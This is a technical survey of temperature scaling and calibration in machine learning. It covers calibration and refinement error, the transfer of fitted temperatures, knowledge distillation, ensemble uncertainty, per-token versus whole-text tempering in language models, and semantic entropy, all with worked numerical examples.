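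Other common comparisons have problems that a temperature doesn't solve. Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing models by the AUROC for detecting their own errors, because each model makes different errors and the detection task therefore differs between models. A weak model that fails with low confidence on many easy inputs can score higher than a strong model that fails only on a few deceptive ones. They recommend comparing accuracy after each model rejects the same share of inputs. The expected calibration error is also a poor basis for choosing between models, since a model that always predicts the uniform distribution has an error of zero when the classes are equally common.

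### Calibration error and refinement error

Log loss splits exactly into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that it can't. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use this split to explain what a temperature does. Collect all the inputs that receive the same prediction, and let C be the frequencies of the classes among them. Then

log loss = average KL divergence from C to the prediction + average entropy of C

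The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. In the ten examples, C is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the refinement error is its entropy, 0.898 nats. The remaining 0.245 of the 1.143 loss is calibration error. Fitting the temperature reduces the calibration error to 0.003 and leaves the refinement error unchanged.

Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error equals the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, where a recalibration is any function from predictions to predictions. The best function replaces each prediction with its C. A recalibration that keeps different predictions different, as a temperature does, can't change the refinement error, because the same inputs still share a prediction. The calibrated log-likelihood therefore estimates minus the refinement error, using a single temperature in place of the best function. The estimate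 is too pessimistic for a model with calibration errors that a temperature can't correct, such as a bias toward one class.

Berta and colleagues also work out a case in which a temperature is enough. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs from each follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. A linear classifier's error rate then depends only on the direction of its weights. They express this as an expertise level a, where the error rate is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below −a/2. The classifier is calibrated when the standard deviation of its logit within each class equals a. At a = 2, the error rate is 15.9%. If the standard deviation is 4, the classifier makes the same errors with too much confidence, and a temperature of 2 removes all the calibration error. If the classes aren't equally common, the correction also needs an added constant.

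Calibration error and refinement error don't reach their lowest values at the same time in training. When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, refinement kept improving after the calibration error had begun to rise. The epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest validation loss was best for neither. They instead chose the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and calibrated the model at the end. For two networks on three image datasets, with ten training runs each, this gave a lower test loss than choosing the epoch by ordinary validation loss and then applying temperature scaling. In a test on tabular data, it also helped on most of the 65 larger datasets, while results on smaller datasets were noisier. Comparing two epochs of one network can therefore mislead in the same way as comparing two networks.

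### Temperatures that do not transfer

The optimal temperature depends on both the model and the inputs. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a fitted temperature carries over to new data. They measured the expected calibration error of four preference-trained language models on multiple-choice questions, after fitting the temperature either on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, or on questions like those in the test.

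| Model | No temperature | Fitted on Alpaca | Fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Without a temperature, Vicuna is the best-calibrated model. OLMo is the best calibrated with the Alpaca temperature, and Llama is with a matching one. Llama and Vicuna are worse calibrated with the Alpaca temperature than with none.

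Jin and colleagues respond by giving the model extra training that rewards higher entropy. On the unfamiliar questions, this gave lower errors than the transferred temperature for three of the four models, though Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. When similar questions were available, the single temperature did better on all four models.

A single temperature can also improve calibration over a whole dataset while worsening it in some domains. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) trained language models of three sizes to choose among listed options in general, medical, legal and financial questions. For the smallest model, a temperature of 1.108 reduced the calibration error over all questions from 1.07% to 0.28%. It also reduced the error on general and legal questions, but raised it from 0.17% to 1.13% on medical questions and from 1.50% to 3.06% on financial ones. The model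 had been overconfident mainly on general questions. After the correction, it was still overconfident on those by 1.4 points and had become underconfident by 1.1 points on medical questions and 2.0 on financial ones. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel when all the questions share the same bins, so the overall error is lower than the error in any single domain.

Applying a temperature can also change which model looks better calibrated. On financial questions, the smallest model had a lower calibration error than the middle one without a temperature (1.50% against 1.98%) but a higher one with it (3.06% against 1.86%). The financial set is small, and Yan and Guo could not establish a reliable difference between neighbouring model sizes on it. They recommend reporting the calibration error for each domain and fitting separate temperatures where the domain of a question is known in advance.

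### Copying a teacher's logits

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher, so it compares two models at every training step. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a label because they include the relative probabilities of the wrong classes. Overconfidence hides that information, and Mattei and Loureiro list difficult distillation among its drawbacks. The usual procedure therefore divides the logits of both networks by the same temperature, often around 4, and minimises the KL divergence between the softened predictions.

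A shared temperature doesn't free the student from the teacher's scale, as Sun, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation*, prove. Suppose the student, with logits z, matches a teacher with logits v exactly. The odds between any two classes are then equal, so

(z_i − z_j)/T = (v_i − v_j)/T

and T cancels. The student's logits must equal the teacher's plus a constant, and the two lists must have the same standard deviation. If the student and the teacher have separate temperatures, the ratio of the standard deviations must equal the ratio of the temperatures.

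Scale also affects comparisons between models that only partly match. Suppose a teacher has logits (4, 2, 0) and two students are compared with it at T = 1. The first student gives (2, 1, 0), which has the right order and relative spacing. The second gives (4, 1, 1.5), which has about the right size but swaps the last two classes. The KL divergence from the teacher is 0.116 for the first student and 0.074 for the second, so the loss is lower for the student with the wrong order.

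Sun and colleagues argue that a small network may be unable to produce logits as widely spread as a large one's, and that it doesn't need to, since it only needs to learn the relations between classes. They therefore standardise each list of logits before applying a temperature and softmax. In the example, the divergence becomes 0 for the student with the right order and 0.093 for the other. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, standardising improved several existing distillation methods and made the basic method competitive with more elaborate ones. *CARE* (2026), a method for distinguishing very similar image categories, applies the same step.

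Another approach gives every input its own temperature. Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, found that at a fixed temperature, the entropy of a teacher's softened predictions on CIFAR-100 ranged from below 2 nats to about 4.5. Raising the temperature from 4 to 5 for only the 5% of training images with the lowest entropy increased the student's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points across four teacher-student pairs. Their full method sets separate temperatures for the teacher and student, each in proportion to that network's largest logit for the input.

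The largest logit changes with the shift, though. If the method divides by the largest logit itself, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0.5, 0), with a confidence of 0.506. The logits (12, 11, 10), which have the same softmax probabilities as (2, 1, 0), become (1, 0.917, 0.833), with a confidence of 0.361. The shift has little effect on the method when a network's logits are nearly centred, which Cattelan and Silva found to be the usual case among image classifiers. For other networks, centring the logits first would remove the effect.

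Distillation of language models usually omits these corrections. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that most methods compare the teacher's and student's predictions at T = 1. The student therefore learns to copy the teacher's probabilities as they are, including any overconfidence.

### The same problem in economics

Economists who study choices met this problem long before it arose for neural networks. In the random-utility model, the coefficients that describe a group's preferences are multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the group's choices become noisier. Suppose one group of shoppers has coefficients of 4 for quality and −2 for price, and another has 2 and −1. Both groups would pay two more units of price for one more unit of quality, so their preferences may be the same, and the second group may just choose more randomly. A company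 that concluded that the first group cares twice as much about quality and price could adopt the wrong strategy for one of the groups.

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for this in 1993. It fits a model to each group separately, then a joint model in which one group's coefficients are a single multiple of the other's. If the joint model fits the choices nearly as well, the groups differ only in scale, and the multiple measures how noisy one group's choices are compared with the other's.

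The test also applies to classifiers. The second model's logits are multiplied by the one positive factor that brings its predictions closest to the first model's, and any remaining divergence counts as disagreement about the classes. For logits (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), the factor is 0.5 and no divergence remains. For (0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0), shrinking the second model's logits always brings its predictions closer to the first's, so the best factor approaches zero, which makes the second model's predictions uniform.

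Later models let the scale vary from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues, 2010) allows for differences in both preference and randomness, and compares this approach with simpler models on ten datasets. Davis, Burton and Kragt relay a warning that even such a model may fail to separate the two, so an apparent difference in scale may come from preferences. The same caution applies when comparing two networks on a single input. With two classes, any two predictions that favour the same class differ only by a scale factor, so a single input can't show whether the networks disagree about the classes or only about scale.

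### What removing the scale costs

In a calibrated model, the scale of the logits is informative. Berta and colleagues studied a Gaussian setting in which two calibrated linear classifiers with error rates of 15.9% and 30.9% have logits with standard deviations of 2 and 1 within each class. The better classifier has larger logits because its higher accuracy justifies more confidence. Standardising both models' logits to the same scale would remove this valid evidence about which model to trust more.

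Standardising each input's logits separately loses even more information. With three classes, the largest standardised logit is at most 1.414, so the softmax confidence at T = 1 can't exceed 0.807. The logits (0.2, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both reach this limit after standardising, although their original confidences were 0.379 and almost 1. In distillation, the loss on standardised logits doesn't constrain the student's confidence. That constraint comes only from the ordinary loss on the labels, which is usually used alongside it.

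Fitting one temperature per model on held-out labels adjusts the model's overall logit scale but keeps the differences in scale between inputs. It is therefore better than standardising the logits for comparing probabilities. Standardised logits suit questions about relations between classes, such as whether two models confuse the same animals. Comparing models without any correction can also make sense when people receive raw probabilities and have no labels to fit a temperature. They are exposed to calibration error as well as refinement error, so ordinary log loss is the relevant measure.

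### Disagreement within an ensemble

The epistemic part of an ensemble's uncertainty, also known as mutual information, measures how much its models' predictions differ on an input. As in the earlier example with two models, it depends on the scale of the logits. For example, if two members have logits (1, 0) and (0, 1), multiplying both lists by the same factor changes the mutual information.

| Scale | Members' top probability | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Total (nats) |
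|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.688 | 0.005 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.111 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.040 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

The epistemic share rises from under 1% to 94%, although each member's preferred class never changes. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so its log loss on such an input is the same at every scale, and we can't tell which row is right from the labels of inputs like this one.

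People often average the predictions of an ensemble's members and then apply one temperature to the average. This corrects the total uncertainty, but it assumes that the aleatoric and epistemic parts are wrong by the same amount. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, see no reason to expect the two errors to match. How much the members disagree depends on choices that people usually make for other reasons, such as the learning rate or whether every member sees the whole training set. With too much regularisation, for example, an ensemble usually overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. A higher temperature then makes familiar inputs look too uncertain, and a lower one makes unfamiliar inputs look too certain.

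JUCAL uses two constants. Let f_m be the logits of member m and f̄ the average of the members' logits. The adjusted logits are

(f̄ + c₂·(f_m − f̄)) / c₁

where c₁ is an ordinary temperature for every member and c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between them. Adding a constant to all of one member's logits makes no difference to the result. JUCAL tries a grid of values for the two constants, computes the average prediction for each pair, and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out examples. The table applies different settings to two members with logits (3, 0) and (1, 0).

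| Setting | Adjusted logits | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1 | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.387 | 0.050 | 0.437 |
| c₁ = 2, c₂ = 1 | (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) | 0.569 | 0.024 | 0.593 |
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 | (4, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.392 | 0.180 | 0.572 |

Doubling either constant raises the total by a similar amount, but the increase is aleatoric for c₁ and epistemic for c₂. The separation isn't always this clean, and Heiss and colleagues point out that no method can adjust one part without affecting the other. Held-out labels can still determine both constants because the members disagree more on some inputs than on others. c₂ has a large effect where they disagree but hardly any where they nearly agree, so the log loss on inputs with near agreement mostly determines c₁.

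The second constant, c₂, can also deal with the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data, whereas a temperature only makes it appear farther out. Suppose the gap between two classes' logits at a distance α is 0.3α for one member and 0.1α for another. As α grows, both members become certain of the same class. With c₂ = 3, the gaps become 0.5α and −0.1α, so the members become certain of opposite classes and the average prediction approaches (0.5, 0.5). Any c₂ above 2 has this effect in this example.

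Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, using ensembles chosen from a large collection of fine-tuned language models. The table gives the log loss on test data.

| Task | 50 members, no correction | 50 members, one temperature after averaging | 50 members, JUCAL | 5 members, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.0349 | 0.0331 | 0.0288 | 0.0290 |
| News | 0.1541 | 0.1510 | 0.1423 | 0.1479 |
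| SST-2 | 0.1137 | 0.1130 | 0.1090 | 0.1143 |
| SetFit | 0.5310 | 0.5309 | 0.4972 | 0.4965 |
| Tweet | 0.4763 | 0.4758 | 0.4680 | 0.4772 |
| IMDB | 0.1050 | 0.1042 | 0.0983 | 0.1005 |

JUCAL's loss was 2% to 13% lower than that of a single temperature. Five members with JUCAL beat fifty with a single temperature on four of the six tasks, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction. JUCAL's prediction sets were up to 20% smaller at the same coverage. Berta and colleagues' result implies that a temperature applied to the average can't reduce the refinement error. JUCAL can reduce it because it uses the members' separate logits and not only their average. Some of the gain doesn't need c₂, since applying a temperature to each member before averaging also improved the ranking of inputs and shrank the prediction sets.

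The log loss measures only the quality of the average prediction, so a low loss is indirect evidence that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is right. A better test is whether the two parts behave as their definitions require. Heiss and colleagues trained ensembles on a tenth of the data and on all of it. With all the data, the epistemic part computed from fifty members was lower on all six tasks, while the aleatoric part showed no consistent trend. They caution that it is still unclear how to compare the sizes of these parts across datasets or ensembles.

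### Different numbers of classes

The maximum entropy of a model's softmax distribution depends on the number of classes. It is 4.6 nats for 100 classes and 6.9 for 1,000. An entropy of 4.5 nats equals that of an even choice among 90 options. With 100 classes, that is close to a uniform distribution, but with 1,000 it is equivalent to ruling out most of the classes.

Dividing the entropy by log K scales it to between 0 and 1 for every model. Yan and Guo rescale confidence in a similar way for questions with 2 to 16 options. Their sharpness score is (K × confidence − 1)/(K − 1), which is 0 for a uniform prediction and 1 for a certain one. A confidence of 0.5 scores 0 with two options, 0.33 with four and 0.47 with sixteen. They warn that the score isn't a probability of being correct, and they use the plain confidence to measure calibration.

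Normalising entropy by log K can mislead when some classes are irrelevant. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes, and someone adds 900 more that it gives practically no probability. The entropy stays at 4.6 nats and the effective number of options at 100, but the normalised entropy falls from 1 to 0.67, even though the model has learned nothing about the original 100 classes. The effective number of options is therefore safer when the lists of classes differ mainly in how many implausible ones they contain, as the vocabularies of language models do.

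The confidence that a given logit scale produces also depends on the number of classes. If the top logit is 2 above the others, which are all equal, the confidence is 0.881 with two classes, 0.069 with 100 and 0.007 with 1,000. To reach 0.881 with 1,000 classes, the gap has to be 8.9. Larger logits in a model with more classes therefore do not by themselves indicate overconfidence. If two models share some classes, one can apply softmax to the shared logits alone, which preserves the odds between those classes. Each model's temperature then needs refitting, because a temperature fitted on all the classes may not suit the smaller set.

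## Temperature and uncertainty in generated text

Unlike a classifier, which applies softmax once per input, a language model applies it once per token, and each chosen token changes the logits for the next one. The earlier result that entropy falls as β rises holds for each of these softmax distributions separately, but not for the distribution over whole texts, which matters when measuring how much several sampled answers differ.

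### Tempering each token or the whole text

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Tempering the whole text means raising this product to the power β for every possible text and dividing by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, so nobody can compute that sum. Software instead divides the logits by T and normalises at each step. Mattei and Loureiro call this "myopic" temperature scaling, a term from a 2023 paper by Shih and colleagues.

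They show the difference with a toy model that generates two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.01 after a 0 and 0.51 after a 1. The table gives the entropy of the pair in nats.

| β | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the first token | Average entropy of the second token | Entropy of the pair, each step tempered | Entropy of the pair, whole text tempered |
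|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 | 0.898 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.688 | 0.378 | 1.067 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.427 | 1.046 | 0.0001 |

The first four columns show per-step tempering. Cooling from β = 2 to β = 10 raises the pair's entropy from 1.053 to 1.077 nats, slightly above its value without tempering.

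The second token is split almost evenly between two values after a 1 and is almost certain after a 0. Cooling makes a 1 more likely as the first token, so the near-even split occurs more often. Up to β = 2, cooling also removes the small uncertainty that remains after a 0, and total uncertainty falls. Beyond that, there is almost no uncertainty left to remove after a 0. The near-even split sharpens slowly because its probabilities, 0.51 and 0.49, are so close, so the growing probability of a 1 as the first token raises total uncertainty until β is about 10. Mattei and Loureiro describe the first token settling on 0 as β falls, with more uncertainty after a 0, but the probabilities they give imply that it settles on 1 as β rises, with more uncertainty after a 1.

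Whole-text tempering avoids the problem because it weights the tempered probability of each first token by the sum of its continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power β. At β = 2 this sum is 0.980 after a 0 and 0.500 after a 1, which lowers the probability of starting with a 1 to 0.356. As β grows, whole-text tempering approaches the single most probable text, 00, which has a probability of 0.485 in the original model. Per-step tempering approaches 11, which has a probability of 0.260.

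Whole-text and per-step tempering can differ even when every text is equally likely. Suppose a model picks a whole number from 1 to 12 with equal probability and writes it one digit at a time. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, explain how to convert such a distribution into next-token probabilities. Each token gets the total probability of the answers that continue with it, divided by the total for all answers still possible. The first digit is 1 with probability 1/3, because four of the twelve numbers start with it, and each digit from 2 to 9 has probability 1/12. At β = 2, whole-text tempering changes nothing, because all twelve numbers are equally likely. Per-step tempering raises the probability of a leading 1 to 2/3, so the model writes 12 four times as often as 7.

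If earlier tokens had no effect on later ones, per-step and whole-text tempering would give the same results. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real language models behave like their example. They report that Shih and colleagues got a better trade-off between quality and diversity by approximating whole-text tempering than by using per-step tempering.

### Semantic entropy

The entropy over texts counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures uncertainty about the meaning instead. One samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, usually with a second model that judges whether two answers imply each other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities. If six of ten answers mean one thing, three another and one a third, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a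 semantic entropy of 0.898 nats.

This version estimates the probabilities by counting. Another version adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group, then normalises the sums. Temperature can affect which answers are sampled, the probabilities used as weights, or both.

Counting sampled answers and also weighting them by probability can count the same information twice. Suppose a question has three one-token answers with different meanings, and the model gives them the probabilities of the running example, (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). With many samples at T = 1, counting how often each answer appears recovers these probabilities and an entropy of 0.832 nats. If each sample, including repeats, is also weighted by its probability, each answer's total weight is proportional to its squared probability. Normalising gives (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), the softmax of the doubled logits,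 with an entropy of 0.441 nats. More generally, in this simple case, sampling at one inverse temperature and weighting at another gives the distribution at the sum of the two.

Answers usually have several tokens, and long answers have tiny probabilities. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of raising an answer's probability to the power of one over its length. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.5 at every token then has a weight of 0.5 instead of about 0.001. In effect, this applies a temperature equal to the number of tokens to the probability of the whole answer.

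### Low temperatures hide disagreement

The count-based measure is zero whenever all the sampled answers agree. The table shows how quickly this becomes the usual outcome with ten samples for the one-token question above.

| Sampling T | Probability of the top answer | Entropy of the answers (nats) | Chance that all ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.832 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.441 | 24% |
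| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.093 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 99.95% |

At T = 0.1 the measure would nearly always be zero, both for this question and for one on which the model was far more certain, so it couldn't rank them. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) warns that measures based on sampling are not expected to work at all at very low temperatures. With ten samples, a count-based entropy also can't exceed log 10, or 2.303 nats.

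A model with sharply peaked probabilities has the same problem at T = 1. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* points out that short answers sampled from such a model are often duplicates, and that the results vary a lot between runs. It proposes beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step and so returns different answers without random draws. With beam search, temperature doesn't affect how often an answer appears, but it still affects any weights computed from the probabilities.

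### Choosing a sampling temperature

Kuhn and colleagues sampled at T = 0.5, and a later version of semantic entropy used T = 1. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested whether any fixed temperature works generally. They used four models with 7 to 40 billion parameters and four sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (Natural Questions), arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) and biology (BioASQ). They used AUROC to score how well each uncertainty measure separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy worked best for Falcon-40B at T = 0.6 on trivia and T = 0.3 on arithmetic, and for the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct at T = 1.0 on trivia.

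Their remedy is to draw one answer at each of five evenly spaced temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. They compared this with the best fixed temperature for each model and dataset, chosen on the test questions themselves. They also compared it with the fixed temperature that did best on average for other models and datasets, and with a fixed temperature picked at random. The comparisons included AUROC values for semantic entropy.

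| Model and questions | Best fixed T, chosen on the test | Five temperatures | Best T elsewhere | Random T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.824 | 0.754 | 0.735 | 0.728 |
| Falcon-40B, trivia | 0.845 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Falcon-40B, arithmetic | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.654 | 0.689 |
| Falcon-7B, biology | 0.773 | 0.739 | 0.773 | 0.721 |

Averaged over all the measures, models and datasets, the five-temperature method fell 3.77% short of the best fixed temperature, compared with 5.34% for the temperature carried over from elsewhere and 5.85% for a random one. Cecere and colleagues describe their method as statistically on a par with the best fixed temperature. A shortfall of 0.07, as for Mistral on trivia, is large enough to matter, and finding no significant difference does not show that two methods are equal. But the best fixed temperature was chosen on the test questions,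 which inflates that baseline's performance.

The average also includes P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. The five-temperature method did badly on this measure, falling 9.2% short on average, compared with 6.5% for a random temperature. For semantic entropy alone, the average shortfalls were in the expected order, at 3.0%, 5.1% and 6.8%. The method is a reasonable default for sampled answers when there are no labels for tuning. It does lose some evidence, because the measures treat an answer that changes at T = 0.325 the same as one that changes only at T = 1, although the first is a stronger sign of uncertainty.

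Some results depend less on the sampling temperature. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) studied a model that solves arithmetic problems step by step. After each step, Zhao sampled five completions of the solution at T = 0.7 and computed the entropy of their final answers. On 300 problems, the model was right 68.8% of the time when this entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance between steps, and 46.8% of the time otherwise. The total drop in entropy did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06).

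In repeated tests at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, the gap in accuracy ranged from 14.4 to 23.1 percentage points. The gap plausibly persists because the scale of the logits should affect whether entropy rises or falls less than it affects the entropy's value. Temperature still has some influence because lower temperatures produce more chains of reasoning with zero entropy at every step, and these count as chains whose entropy never rises.

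*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) used sampling to estimate how likely a reasoning model is to give a post a certain label. The best sampling temperature was between 0.7 and 1.0. At temperatures up to 1, more samples kept helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

### Fitting the temperature instead

Lamb and colleagues fitted a single temperature per model and dataset, using about 60,000 questions with known answers. The fit uses only the probabilities of tokens, not their meanings. They then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 new questions from the tempered model and used the share of answers in the largest group as its confidence. For comparison, they trained a small network to predict a separate temperature for every token. The table gives the calibration error of the count-based confidence. SQuAD questions come with a passage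 that contains the answer, and the models get about 95% of them right.

| Model and questions | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T | A temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.149 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.204 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.315 |
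| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.152 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.139 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

The single fitted temperature gave large improvements on the two harder datasets, except for Mistral on TriviaQA, where T = 0.5 was just as good. On SQuAD it didn't improve calibration for any of the models. It beat the per-token temperature in eight of the nine rows. Lamb and colleagues' explanation is that a more flexible method adapts mainly to filler words, which are common but carry little meaning, whereas a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

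The columns for the two fixed temperatures are hard to reconcile with theory. Qwen answers only about a third of the Natural Questions correctly, so its error of 0.487 at T = 1 must come mainly from overconfidence. Halving the temperature should make the samples agree more often and increase the error, but the error fell to 0.319, and it also fell for every other model on both harder datasets. The two-token example shows that per-step cooling can raise entropy, but this should happen too rarely to explain a lower error in all six cases. The results look as though the 0.5 setting flattened the distributions. Lamb and colleagues published their code, so readers can check how it applied the temperature before relying on the comparison with T = 0.5.

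Semantic entropy also ranked answers better with the fitted temperature. Some of the reported gain comes from how Lamb and colleagues choose the answer to grade. In their preferred version, they take it from the largest group, so changing the temperature can change which answers are right, and the methods then face different detection tasks. In the older version, the graded answer uses the most likely token at each step, which temperature doesn't change. With count-based entropy for Qwen, the older version gave AUROCs at T = 1, T = 0.5 and the fitted temperature of 0.755, 0.833 and 0.849 on TriviaQA, and 0.590, 0.653 and 0.707 on SQuAD. The preferred version gave 0.569, 0.666 and 0.780 on SQuAD. Fitting helped in both versions, but the gain on SQuAD was about half as large in the older one, which is the cleaner comparison.

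### When the margins are too large

Post-training can leave a language model with very large logit margins. When the model chooses among four answer letters, temperature scaling can still turn these margins into informative confidence scores if they vary usefully from question to question. This is harder for free text because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context.

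Suppose the top token's logit is 15 above that of the one serious alternative and 25 above those of 50,000 irrelevant tokens. At temperature T = 1, the top token has nearly all the probability. At T = 2, the irrelevant tokens together have about 16%, while the serious alternative has only 0.05%. T has to be 10.8 to make the alternative a quarter as likely as the top token, at which point the irrelevant tokens have more than 99.9% of the probability. As T rises, the text therefore becomes nonsense long before the samples show a real choice between the two answers.

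Baldelli and colleagues asked 12 models to produce one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, and compared 1,000 draws with the correct distribution. No sampling temperature gave the original models both valid numbers and the right spread. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did better than its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on examples reduced the error by a median factor of two to four, including on distributions that were not in the training data. It changes the gaps between logits individually, which temperature can't do. Fine-tuning also made many of the models worse at arithmetic word problems.

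There can be useful uncertainty earlier in a generated text even when the margins at the end are large. A reasoning model may be almost certain of its final label given the reasoning it has just written, but reach a different label if it reasons again. The content-moderation work therefore averages the label's probability over many sampled chains of reasoning, which estimates the label's overall probability by the law of total probability. If the probability of "harmful" is 0.99 after seven chains and 0.01 after three, the average is 0.696, even though the model is almost certain of its label after each chain.

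Müller and colleagues found the same in a much larger test, with 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. The models' stated confidence, their judgments of whether their own answers were true, and combined token probabilities were all poorly calibrated. But the share of ten sampled answers that reached the same conclusion was well calibrated, even for models whose answer-letter probabilities had collapsed.

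However, agreement among samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Semantic Energy, discussed earlier, tries to detect such errors from the token logits, but the average of those logits isn't guaranteed to mean anything.

### Interfaces that return only some log-probabilities

Many people use language models through an interface that returns the log-probabilities of only a few of the most likely tokens. Log-probabilities do not contain the shift, so these users cannot recover the maximum logit or the energy score. They cannot centre the logits either, because that requires the mean over the full vocabulary. Subtracting the mean of the returned log-probabilities instead gives values that depend on how many tokens the interface returns.

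The difference between two returned log-probabilities equals the difference between the tokens' logits, so the logit margin is exact if the top two tokens are in the list. Confidence and the odds between any two listed tokens are also exact, but other quantities, such as entropy, have to be bounded. Suppose an interface returns five tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. The remaining 0.06 belongs to tokens that each have at most 0.02. The entropy is lowest if three tokens share it equally and highest if all the unlisted tokens do, so it lies between 1.27 and 1.86 nats, equivalent to an even choice among 3.6 to 6.4 options.

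With a complete list, tempering the log-probabilities gives the same result as tempering the logits, as Mattei and Loureiro show. With a partial list, the direction matters:

| Temperature | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.341 |

Lowering the temperature makes the missing tokens negligible, so the partial list is almost as good as the full one. Raising the temperature gives them more weight, by an amount that depends on how the 0.06 probability is divided among them. Correcting an overconfident model requires a temperature above 1, where the partial list is less informative. The list is still enough for a task with a few fixed answers that all appear in it, because softmax over those answers needs only the differences between their logits.

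Reported log-probabilities also depend on whether the interface applies the temperature before reporting them. If it does, the gaps between tokens at T = 0.5 will be twice as large as at T = 1 for the same prompt.

Some interfaces return only text. Cecere and colleagues used Llama through such an interface and could compute only the measures based on counts. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) note that even the entropy of a single token must then be estimated by repeated sampling. They add that too high a temperature inflates the uncertainty, while too low a temperature hides real inconsistency. They also mention scoring the text with a separate open model, which takes less computation. All of that model's token probabilities are available, but they measure its own uncertainty about the text, at its own logit scale.
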